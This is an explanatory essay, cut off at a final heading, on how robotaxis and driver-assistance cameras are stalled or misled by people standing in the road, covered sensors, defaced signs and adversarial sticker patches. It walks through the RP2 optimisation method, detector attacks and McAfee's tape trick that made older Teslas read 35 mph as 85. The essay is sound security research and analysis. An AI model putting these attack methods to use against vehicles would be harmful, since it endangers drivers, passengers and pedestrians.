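# Low-tech interference with robotaxis and other machines that see in public

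## How driverless cars see the street and why they stop

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives within a mapped service area with nobody at the wheel. Other machines that see public streets include street cameras and ordinary cars that read speed-limit signs for a human driver. Since 2017, people have stopped, blinded and misled such machines with traffic cones, tape, paint, bags, fire and their own bodies. Over the same years, security researchers have worked on a more technical method, the adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model make mistakes. How much danger these patches add depends on what the cruder methods can already do, and that depends on how the machines see and what makes them stop.

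### From sensors to motion

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. The company's sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radar units, with a range of up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024).

Lidar measures distance by sending out millions of laser pulses a second and timing each one's return, which gives the shape and position of whatever the light hit. Cameras capture colour and writing, so the car depends on them for traffic lights and the text of signs. Radar measures how fast things move and works through rain, fog and dust. The sensors' fields of view overlap on purpose, so covering one lens removes only one of several views of the same stretch of road. Waymo (2026) claims that lidar and radar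 in its new sensor system let the car keep perceiving its surroundings when a camera's view is limited, and the cameras have their own cleaning systems for grime and ice.

The car also carries a detailed stored map. Waymo's safety report (2020) lists kerbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs among the map's contents. The software compares the map with live sensor data to work out where the car is, more precisely than satellite positioning would allow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, a kind of memory that frees computing power for whatever is new on the street, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

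The software builds a list of objects from these inputs. Detection finds each object and labels it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a cone. Tracking follows it from moment to moment and estimates its speed, heading and acceleration. The software also interprets groups of objects, so a row of cones across a lane counts as a closed lane. Prediction then works out several paths that each moving object might take. A pedestrian, for example, is slower than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly. Finally, planning sets a route and then the exact trajectory, speed and steering.

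The 2020 report treats these steps as separate components. The current software does much of the work in large neural networks, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), handles rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, the car has room to pass, but the second network can signal that it should turn around. Both networks feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that risks a collision.

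### Why the car stops

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car and stays there. The detection software places a person a metre from the bumper, and the prediction software generates several possible next moves, including a step towards the car. Every path forward now crosses space that the person occupies or could occupy a moment later, so the planner can't produce one that would pass the validation layer, and the car stays where it is. Waymo's descriptions of the software don't include distances, but they imply that the car moves only along a path that its software can check and find clear. An object that is too close has the same effect as a person.

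Robotaxi companies defend this caution as deliberate. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), a spokesperson for Cruise, then Waymo's rival in San Francisco, said that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods because they are designed to err on the side of caution when the safest path is unclear. Waymo's spokesman also gave safety as the reason for sudden stops. The trade-off seems reasonable in general, since a needless stop mostly wastes time while a needless advance can kill someone. But it also lets anyone willing to stand in the road hold up a car, whereas a human driver might edge forward and count on the person to give way.

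A covered sensor can stop a car even when the road is clear, because the software has less evidence that it is clear. One dirty lens may not matter, since the sensors' coverage overlaps. Waymo's 2026 account of its sensors gives no threshold for how much loss is too much. In its 2020 safety report, Waymo commits more generally to having the car bring itself to a safe stop after any system failure, a state engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Someone covering a sensor is usually also standing next to the car, which can itself make the car stop, so the two causes are hard to distinguish in practice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* concerns a night ride in San Francisco during which somebody reportedly blocked a Waymo's sensors while two passengers sat inside. A bystander could not have told whether the blocked sensors or the person nearby kept the car from moving.

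Driverless cars also stop for more mundane reasons. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) tells police and fire crews that the car will not drive itself with a door open, an airbag deployed or the parking brake on, and that after a collision it brakes to a full stop and alerts staff. Riders leave doors ajar often enough that tow-truck operators in Los Angeles take paid calls to shut them, as Skye Jacobs described in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*.

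### What happens to a stopped car

The car turns on its hazard lights when it has pulled over or has stood for an extended period. Meanwhile, its software can send a request to remote assistance, the company staff who help stuck robotaxis from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an odd arrangement of cones makes it unclear which lane is closed. The agent looks at live feeds from the car's cameras, which can be rewound, and at a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent may then confirm that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

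In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked companies with driverless vehicles how much their remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck acts on a suggestion from staff only if its own software finds a safe way to do so. Waymo replied that its agents answer in seconds, that the car can reject the answer, and that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before an agent responds. Tesla gives its staff more control and, as a last resort, lets them drive a stuck robotaxi directly at no more than 10 mph.

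This arrangement works much better when the car is uncertain than when it is blocked. An agent can tell the car which lane a row of cones closes, but no advice can make room when somebody is standing against the bumper. Software that rejects unsafe suggestions ought to reject a suggestion to drive forward. The remaining options are to wait, call the police or send someone. Waymo tells riders that if the car cannot continue, support staff will stay on the line until a roadside team arrives, which it says takes a few minutes. The team can then drive the car away manually.

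A robotaxi stalls when its software keeps it standing in the road. A stall is usually short when one car needs help, but it can last much longer when many do. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some first sent a request for confirmation and waited for the reply. From about 5 pm, requests came faster than staff could answer them, cars stood at intersections, and the company suspended service within the hour. California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to that regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 such events in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, when 829 of its cars drove there. Over 96% of the events ended with the car driving on by itself.

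That total is a rough measure of stalls because it includes waits in ordinary congestion, as Waymo pointed out, and the filing does not show how long beyond two minutes the cars stood. The bottleneck in remote help is clearer, since in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any one time, or one for every 43 cars.

The outage also raised the question of what counts as a safe stop. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, meaning they can reach a safe stop with no human ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must still be available. His point also applies to interference, since a stop that protects the person in front of the car may trap its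 riders and block an ambulance behind it.

### Cars that read signs for a human driver

Most of the research on adversarial patches for road signs applies to cars with driver-assistance systems rather than driverless cars. A driver-assistance system is software that helps a human driver, who stays responsible for the car and has to watch the road at all times. One common function is traffic sign recognition, which finds and reads road signs in camera images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of this function at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Often the car only displays the sign to the driver, but some cars, including Teslas, also react to it.

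A robotaxi's stored map includes permanent stop signs, so the car still has a record of a sign when a sticker interferes with the camera's view of it. Temporary signs have no such backup. The map probably protects against tampered signs, but nobody outside Waymo can say how much, because the company does not explain which source prevails when the map and camera disagree.

The assisted car's backup is the driver, who can see the stop sign perfectly well if he or she is looking. That is a real safeguard and an imperfect one. When Waymo's engineers tested a freeway system of their own in 2012, the people behind the wheel came to trust it too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. (The company uses this result to argue for its own product, but over-trust is a reasonable thing to worry about whoever reports it.)

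Robotaxis and cars with human drivers have different weak points. Standing in the road or putting a traffic cone on the hood is mainly a problem for robotaxis, because a human driver can get out and remove the cone. Tampering with signs matters most for cars that rely on a camera to read them, though bad enough damage affects human drivers too. Covered cameras affect both kinds of car, but only the robotaxi has no driver to watch the road.

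### Crude interference and adversarial patches

Crude interference means stopping or misleading a machine by everyday methods that require no knowledge of its software. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes a case in which two men in San Francisco stood in front of a robotaxi and asked the passenger for her phone number while the car stayed still.

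An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimized to make a vision model err. A typical one is a sticker on a stop sign that looks like graffiti to a passer-by but causes a camera-based detector to miss the sign. To make one, researchers digitally place a starting pattern on many pictures of the sign and run them through a vision model, which scores how confidently it detects the sign. A program uses the model's mathematics to calculate which small change in the colour of each dot would lower that score, then makes all the changes together. It repeats this many times, over pictures that vary in distance, angle and light, until the score stays low in most of them and the pattern is ready to print.

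Computing the patch requires a model whose workings are open to inspection, and carmakers keep theirs closed. Researchers therefore compute it on a publicly available model and then try it on the real car, hoping that the car's model shares the same weakness. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign or object, from appearing attacks, which make it detect one that is not there, for instance with a printed poster. Hiding attacks are harder than appearing attacks on cars that remember a sign once they have seen it.

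Whatever the method, interference with a car can have four outcomes:

1. The car stalls.
2. The car misses something real, such as a stop sign under a bag or behind a successful hiding attack.
3. The car reacts to something unreal. It may brake for a sign on a poster, or for a genuine sign that somebody has moved to the wrong street.
4. The car misreads a sign. It detects the sign but takes it for another, say a higher speed limit.

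A stall is by far the easiest of these to cause, and everyone nearby can see it. The other three could be worse because they can happen at speed and without warning, although the driver of an assisted car has a chance to correct them. Paint and tape, not just patches, can in principle cause all three.

That overlap is the reason to ask about marginal danger, which is the harm, weighted by its likelihood, that a new means of attack adds to what existing means can already do. If a patch could make a robotaxi stall, its marginal danger would be close to zero, because a person can do the same by standing in front of it. A patch that hid a stop sign from cameras would add more, provided that it worked on cars people actually drive and that drivers and road crews took longer to notice it than to notice a missing sign.

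## Stickers on stop signs, and the objection that a sign can be knocked down (2017 to 2018)

One of the best-known adversarial patches is a set of black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that such stickers could make an image classifier label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Other researchers soon doubted that it would work on software that has to find a sign in a street scene. A group at Google Brain and Princeton asked why anyone would use stickers when they could knock the sign down.

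### How RP2 computes its stickers

Earlier attacks altered a digital image, often by changing every dot a little. That doesn't carry over well to a real sign. An attacker can't repaint the background, a camera may not pick up tiny changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The car also keeps moving, so the sign's size and angle in the picture keep changing. RP2 puts these constraints into a single quantity and searches for the change $\delta$ to the sign's colours that makes it as small as possible:

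$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The last term measures how badly the attack fails. In it, $x_i$ is a picture of the stop sign, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The loss $J$ is large when the classifier's output is far from that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pictures drawn from $X^V$, a collection that shows the sign from many distances and angles and in different light. The function $T_i$ shifts and turns the pattern to match the sign's position in each picture.

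This averaging lets the stickers keep working as the camera moves. A pattern computed for one picture can depend on fine detail that vanishes when the camera moves back a metre. Such a pattern scores badly in the average because it fails on most of the other pictures. The team photographed real signs under varied conditions, then added random crops and brightness changes by computer. They used real photographs because they thought artificial distortions alone would miss some physical effects.

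The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and multiplying $\delta$ by it removes every change outside the chosen area. A mask that covered the whole octagon produced a poster that looked like a faded stop sign. Smaller masks produced stickers that looked like "love" and "hate" graffiti, or blocks that could pass for abstract art. The first term of the formula keeps the changes small, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that term gets. The non-printability score, NPS, rises when the pattern needs colours that a printer can't produce.

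None of these stickers is hard to see. The team's idea was that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it.

### What the team tested

The team attacked two classifiers that it had built. One recognized 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other used a German set of signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7%.

For the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. The American classifier labelled the poster as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15, and did the same with the block stickers. The graffiti stickers worked in 10 of the 15. The German classifier labelled the block-sticker sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 12. The team counted a success only if the classifier had labelled an untouched sign correctly from the same spot.

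The margins were sometimes small. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the American classifier gave the sign with block stickers a 37% score for "Speed Limit 45" and 31% for "Stop".

The team also filmed the sign from a phone mounted on a car, driving towards it at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet away, and ran the American classifier on every tenth frame. It read the sign as a speed limit in all of those frames with the poster and in 84.8% with the block stickers. The German classifier misread the sign in 87.5% of frames with its own version of the block stickers.

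These drive-by figures measure only the classifiers' performance. The car just carried the phone, and no driving software took part. The researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they later cropped more loosely and at random, the block stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers failed to label the sign "Stop" in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which is arguably the result that matters for safety. The team had full access to both models and left open whether the method would work without it.

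Researchers have nevertheless kept using RP2 as a laboratory benchmark. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reuses RP2's published sticker positions for stop signs, and a variant of RP2 beat every other attack in that paper's comparison.

### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier labels a picture that mostly shows one object. A detector receives a whole street scene, draws boxes around the things it finds and labels each box. A car needs a detector because its camera images show whole scenes and aren't cropped to single objects.

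Before RP2 appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois had doubted the danger to detectors in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They fixed printed signs carrying older kinds of attack to a real stop sign. They drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO, a widely used detector, running in the car. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. The group argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, so an attack that works only from certain distances would do little harm.

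Their indoor tests suggested that distance was the reason. When signs printed on office paper were photographed from half a metre, one attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. From a metre and a half, the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. But the group had computed each pattern from a single picture, without the averaging over distance and angle that RP2 relies on, so the drive-by test is good evidence against the older attacks but provides little evidence about RP2.

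The group's next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), did address RP2. The group ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They also did well on full-resolution copies of the videos, which the RP2 team supplied.

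Lu and colleagues blamed the hand cropping. A tight crop, resized to a standard shape, removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers appear in nearly the same place every time. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern's position varies from one box to the next. The RP2 classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which changing a few pixels has a large effect. YOLO uses a larger area and the sign's surroundings. The group claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

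Both sides helped change that within about two months. The RP2 team's *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. In the same month, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that patterns computed over frames from many videos fooled Faster R-CNN and, to some extent, YOLO.

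The former sceptics had to change the sign drastically to fool the detector. Of the three patterns they printed, only the most extreme worked on the road. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with that pattern in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. Even then, it detected one version of the altered sign in 26 of 27 frames when the sign was close and seen against the sky. When the group confined the pattern to a small part of the sign, as stickers would, the attack worked only occasionally.

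The RP2 team did better with stickers after changing the objective. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 chances to find a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore replaced the old loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

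Here $s$ runs over the cells, $b$ over the boxes in each cell, and $y$ is the label "Stop". Once the highest probability falls below the detector's threshold, the sign goes undetected. The program also moved and rotated the sign at random during the computation, because early patterns had failed whenever the sign changed position in the picture.

The team computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, to see whether the attack would carry over to a model it was not designed for. These are the shares of frames in which each detector missed the sign:

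| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The bottom right figure, by far the lowest, is the closest match for someone attacking a real car, who would be working outdoors with stickers and without access to the car's model. The team gave no matching figures for an untouched sign, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors.

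The videos also began only 30 feet from the sign. A car at 30 mph covers that in about 0.7 seconds, so it would have to detect the sign much earlier. The team noticed that from far away, or in poor light, the camera lost the details of the pattern and the attack failed.

The same paper reports preliminary tests of an attack that makes stop signs appear where there are none. When several copies of a sticker were put on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues instead made a detector mistake a stop sign for something else. They replaced the face of the sign with a poster of a computed pattern, and in drive-by tests Faster R-CNN consistently identified it as an object they had chosen.

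By mid-2018, experiments had disproved the claim that physical patterns can't fool detectors. It remained more doubtful that small stickers could fool a detector the attacker had never seen. Eykholt and colleagues also stressed that they had attacked only a detector, and that the effect on a complete driving system was an open question. Researchers did not test production cars until later.

### The argument from the knocked-down sign

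Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set the technical dispute aside and asked what a real attacker would do. They mainly criticized more than fifty papers on defending models against small changes to images. Many of those papers cited security as the reason for the work, and the stop sign was perhaps their most common example.

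In the laboratory version of the problem, the attacker receives an image and may alter it only slightly, but on the street an attacker can deface the sign in any way or change whatever stands around it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could defeat only with changes too small to notice, and they found no compelling case. They also point out that RP2's stickers are far from subtle.

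An attacker who is willing to change a sign visibly has simpler options than stickers, such as putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over. None of these requires any knowledge of machine learning, whereas stickers take expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign down also defeats the detector every time, in any light and from any angle, because there is no longer a sign to detect. The paper includes a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground, and people do steal and knock down real ones.

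The next step in the argument is that designers have to make the car safe when sign detection fails, whatever the cause. Wind blows signs over, some intersections lack a sign they ought to have, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. Even a perfect detector can't find a sign that isn't there. This seems to me the strongest step, because if the designers succeed, a stickered sign should do little harm, and if they fail, an attacker can knock the sign down and doesn't need stickers.

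The last step is what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the system to get an ordinary input wrong. It succeeds as often as the model errs, and every defence in their survey left some errors. Several defences made models more resistant to small changes but raised their ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier. To illustrate it, they collected pictures that users had posted of a phone app built to tell hot dogs from everything else. Without knowing anything about the model, the users had found that it misclassified a granola bar and a traffic cone.

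For stop signs, this step is weaker than the others. The German classifier in the RP2 tests labelled 99.4% of the team's 181 stop-sign photographs correctly, which leaves about one error to exploit, and an attacker can't choose where such errors happen. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, dissents in it, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. In their first study, Lu and colleagues had found that a detector's ordinary mistakes looked random from one picture to the next, while the effects of an attack were consistent. If a car classifies a sign by a vote over many frames, random mistakes will cancel out, but a consistent mistake can still decide the result.

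The rest of the argument spread quickly. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey of the field by Serban, Poll and Visser, repeated that covering or removing a stop sign is easier than computing a pattern for it. Gilmer and colleagues applied similar reasoning to licence plates.

### Where the argument holds

The objection is strongest when an attacker only needs the sign to go undetected, for example to make cars run through a particular intersection. Knocking the sign down is then both easier and more dangerous than putting stickers on it. It defeats every camera that relies on seeing the sign, while the stickers of 2018 hid the sign from a detector they were not designed to fool in fewer than one in five outdoor frames. It also removes the warning for human drivers, including the driver of an assisted car, who could have read a stickered sign and braked.

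The objection weakens when the attack has to last. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may stay in use for longer. Suppose a road crew replaces a knocked-down sign after one day but leaves a stickered one up for a hundred. If the same number of cars pass each day, the stickers could fail on 99 cars out of 100 and still cause as many missed signs among cars that depend on cameras. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a success rate per frame can't settle the comparison, which also depends on how long each attack lasts. The RP2 experiments tested classifiers, not how long passers-by or road crews would tolerate the stickers.

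It is less clear that stickers are easier to deny than knocking a sign down. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler attack may be easier to deny, and stickers that look like graffiti might well pass for a prank. But a fallen sign can be blamed on wind or a careless driver, whereas an investigator who recognizes a computed pattern will know it was put there deliberately.

Stickers are most useful to an attacker who wants to cause an error that human drivers wouldn't make. Someone hoping to discredit a robotaxi company, for instance, would gain little from an intersection where everyone crashes. If human drivers kept stopping at a stickered sign and only the company's cars drove through, the failure would look like the company's fault. Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign can't easily do this, because people notice it too. This threat is narrower than the one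 usually associated with the stop-sign example, but the objection that an attacker could simply knock the sign down doesn't apply to it.

A robotaxi's stored map makes both methods less effective, because it still records a stop sign that has stickers on it or has been knocked down. A knocked-down sign goes undetected every time, but the car may stop anyway. The map helps less against a fake stop sign, because a sign missing from the map could be a real one that a road crew put up that morning.

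## Stolen, taped and defaced signs (1996 to 2026)

A missing stop sign endangers human drivers as well as cars that rely on cameras. Just before midnight on February 7, 1996, a Camaro carrying three 18-year-olds entered an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping. A truck that had the right of way hit it from the side and killed all three. Investigators found the intersection's stop sign lying on the ground.

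Local rumours led the police to three housemates aged 19 and 20. They admitted stealing about twenty road signs but denied touching this one. In May 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, apparently the first multiple manslaughter conviction in the United States to result from sign vandalism, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Each received 30 years, suspended after 15. According to The Spokesman-Review, the judge told one of them that he didn't believe they had meant to kill anyone.

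In *Miller v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal overturned the manslaughter convictions because of two errors in the prosecutor's closing argument. The first concerned when the signs were stolen. According to testimony, the stop sign was still upright the day before the crash, but the defendants said they had stolen the other signs several days earlier. The only evidence that the thefts happened the day before the crash came from a friend, who said of the defendants, "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". She also urged jurors to judge one defendant's honesty by his eye movements, as if a deputy's testimony about body language were expert evidence. The judges held that the two errors together had tainted the verdict in an extremely close case, and they ordered a new trial. Two of the three judges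 found the evidence sufficient for a jury, while the third thought it too weak to have gone to one. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001.

Nobody has established how the sign came down. The National Registry of Exonerations describes a defence witness who saw a truck reversing towards the sign the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he came back after lunch. Other witnesses later swore that it had been down for days. The case is therefore strong evidence that a missing stop sign can kill, but it does little to show that vandals removed this one. If the later witnesses were right, drivers passed the fallen sign for days before anyone put it back, so the effect of simply knocking a sign down may last longer than one would expect from such an obvious attack.

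### How many signs are damaged or hidden

Estimates of sign damage differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) reports a belief that vandals damage one sign in ten each year in Iowa, with about 80% of the damaged signs on roads with little traffic. The wording suggests the one-in-ten figure is an informed guess. The paper puts the annual cost across the United States at about $414 million.

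*Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy* (2007) reports that about 2.3% of inspected signs in North Carolina were damaged badly enough each year to need replacing. That figure includes damage from causes other than vandalism. Researchers rode with sign inspectors at night in five of the state's 14 road divisions, then returned by day to measure how well the signs reflected light.

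A 2011 survey of 1,716 signs in Utah found that 93% met the minimum standard for reflecting headlights, but 28% had enough damage to put their legibility in question (Boggs, Heaslip and Louisell, 2013, *Analysis of sign damage and failure*). The 28% figure is twelve times North Carolina's annual rate, but the two don't conflict, because the Utah survey counted damage built up over years and doubtful legibility is a lower bar than needing replacement.

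Plants hide signs too, though the evidence comes from drivers' impressions. In a poll by the RAC, a British motoring organization, 53% of drivers said they frequently noticed signs hidden by vegetation. Road Safety GB's *Half of drivers frequently notice road signs obscured by vegetation* (2024) adds that 42% admitted to accidentally speeding because they couldn't see a sign.

These figures support Gilmer and colleagues' point that a car has to cope with signs it can't read, even when nobody is attacking it.

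### Painted speed limits in Wales

On September 17, 2023, the Welsh Government lowered the default speed limit in most residential areas from 30 mph to 20 mph. More than 469,000 people signed a petition against the change, and vandals damaged the new signs, often by spraying black paint over the "20".

Owen and Thomas (2024) reported in *Increase in vandalism towards speed limit signs* that councils in Gwent, in the south-east, recorded at least 145 incidents of damage to speed limit signs in about six months, compared with 101 in the previous five years. The yearly rate rose roughly fourteenfold. Most of the earlier incidents were in Caerphilly. In Torfaen, Monmouthshire and Blaenau Gwent together, the count went from 13 in five years to at least 87 in those six months. Some of the increase may be because councils and newspapers were watching the new signs more closely, and the counts include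 damage of unknown cause. But such a large increase almost certainly reflects a real campaign.

The damage went beyond paint. Corfield (2024) reports in *Vandals attack more than 150 20mph speed limit signs in Wales* that somebody snapped a 20 mph sign in half in Carmarthenshire. Wrexham Council complained of thefts in *Damaging or removing 20mph signs could cost you* (2023) and said some of the targeted signs were on the approach to schools.

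Even so, vandals probably left most signs alone. The changeover involved more than 30,000 signs across Wales, according to ITV News' *Conwy* (2023). If these were spread evenly among the 22 councils, Gwent's five would have had about 6,800, and 145 incidents would equal about 2% of that number. The true share depends on how many signs each council put up and how often vandals returned to the same one, as they did in the village of Llanrhos.

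How long the paint stayed on a sign depended on the road. A deputy minister told the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, in a written answer (2024) that crews on motorways and trunk roads dealt with graffiti obscuring a regulatory sign within 24 hours of finding it. Most 20 mph limits are on local streets, where councils do the repairs. Flintshire council told ITV News that it replaced or corrected damaged signs immediately. Very few vandals went to court. Gwent Police recorded only two incidents in the period when councils recorded 145, and charged one person. A man who admitted damaging a sign in Caerphilly had to pay £1,285 in fines and costs.

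These accounts discuss risks to drivers and the cost of repairs, but none describes a car that failed to read a speed sign correctly because of the paint. It may have happened without anyone reporting it. If a camera couldn't read a blacked-out "20", the car might keep displaying the old limit, and a driver who noticed would have little reason to tell the council. The vandals were protesting against the speed limit, and nothing suggests they had cars' cameras in mind.

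### From computed stickers to a strip of tape

The clearest example of a car misreading an altered speed limit sign comes from an experiment. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by a research team at the security company. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

The team first reproduced published attacks on image classifiers. It computed stickers that made its own classifier, connected to a webcam, label a stop sign as "Added Lane". It then switched to speed limit signs because, by its account, cars of the time didn't brake for stop signs, but some displayed the speed limit that the camera had read, and a few might act on it.

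The webcam classifier still read the speed limit sign correctly after the team covered parts of it and put stickers in random places, but computed stickers made it read 35 mph as 45 mph. The attack also carried over to three standard image-recognition networks.

Next, the team tested its stickers with two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance equipment, built around a chip called the EyeQ3. Almost immediately, the car read the 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The team then removed stickers to see when the attack would fail. It went from four stickers down to a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle stroke of the "3", and the dashboard still showed 85.

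The wrong number could also change the car's speed. Tesla introduced Speed Assist in 2014, and a driver could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the cruising speed to the detected limit. When the testers did this after passing the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but they braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which overstates what McAfee reported.

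The driver had a larger part in this than the headlines implied. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* describes the car moving slowly with "85" already on the display before the driver turned on cruise control. According to McAfee, the trick seemed to work only the first time the driver turned cruise control on. An inattentive driver might well do so without noticing the number, but an attacker at the roadside couldn't make the driver do it.

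#### Mobileye's reply and newer cameras

Mobileye denied that this was an attack. According to CBS News, its spokesperson said that a human could also read the altered sign as 85, and that the system was meant to support human drivers. The company added that driverless cars would also have maps and other data to check the camera against.

McAfee, by contrast, says many people who saw the taped sign didn't realize that anyone had altered it. Neither company cited a test of drivers reading the sign at speed. But even a driver who misread the digit would probably know that 85 mph made no sense on that road. The 2016 Teslas evidently did not check whether the reading was plausible, which seems a more serious weakness than confusing a 3 with an 8.

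McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape did not fool it, but McAfee described this testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee believed the newest Teslas did not read signs at all. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the older hardware.

McAfee called the work "highly academic". *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, thought it improbable that anyone would use the trick before cars became truly autonomous. The same article quotes Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, who was more worried. She argued that an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings, not to its computer.

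#### Tape compared with computation

McAfee's test comes closest to a direct comparison of crude and computed alterations, because the team tried both on the same kind of sign and the same cars and got the same wrong reading. One short strip of plain tape was enough to make the EyeQ3 camera read 85, so an attacker would have gained nothing from an optimization program. Four odd stickers would also have been easier to notice than the tape.

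McAfee's report describes the stickers as highly reproducible but does not compare their success rate with the tape's. The team also arrived at the tape by removing computed stickers, so they may have learned from the computation where to put it. That probably helped only a little, since anyone who compares a 3 with an 8 can see the difference. The trick also depends on two digits that look alike, so it is a poor guide to hiding a stop sign.

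McAfee's webcam classifier gave the opposite result. Random stickers and partial covering failed to fool it, while computed stickers succeeded. Together, the two results suggest that computing the pattern adds nothing when a camera is weak enough for tape to fool it, but could matter once a supplier has fixed the crude failures. If so, better cameras would reduce the total danger while raising the share of it that comes from computed patterns. One brief test of a 2020 camera can't show whether that happened.

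### How well cars read ordinary and damaged signs

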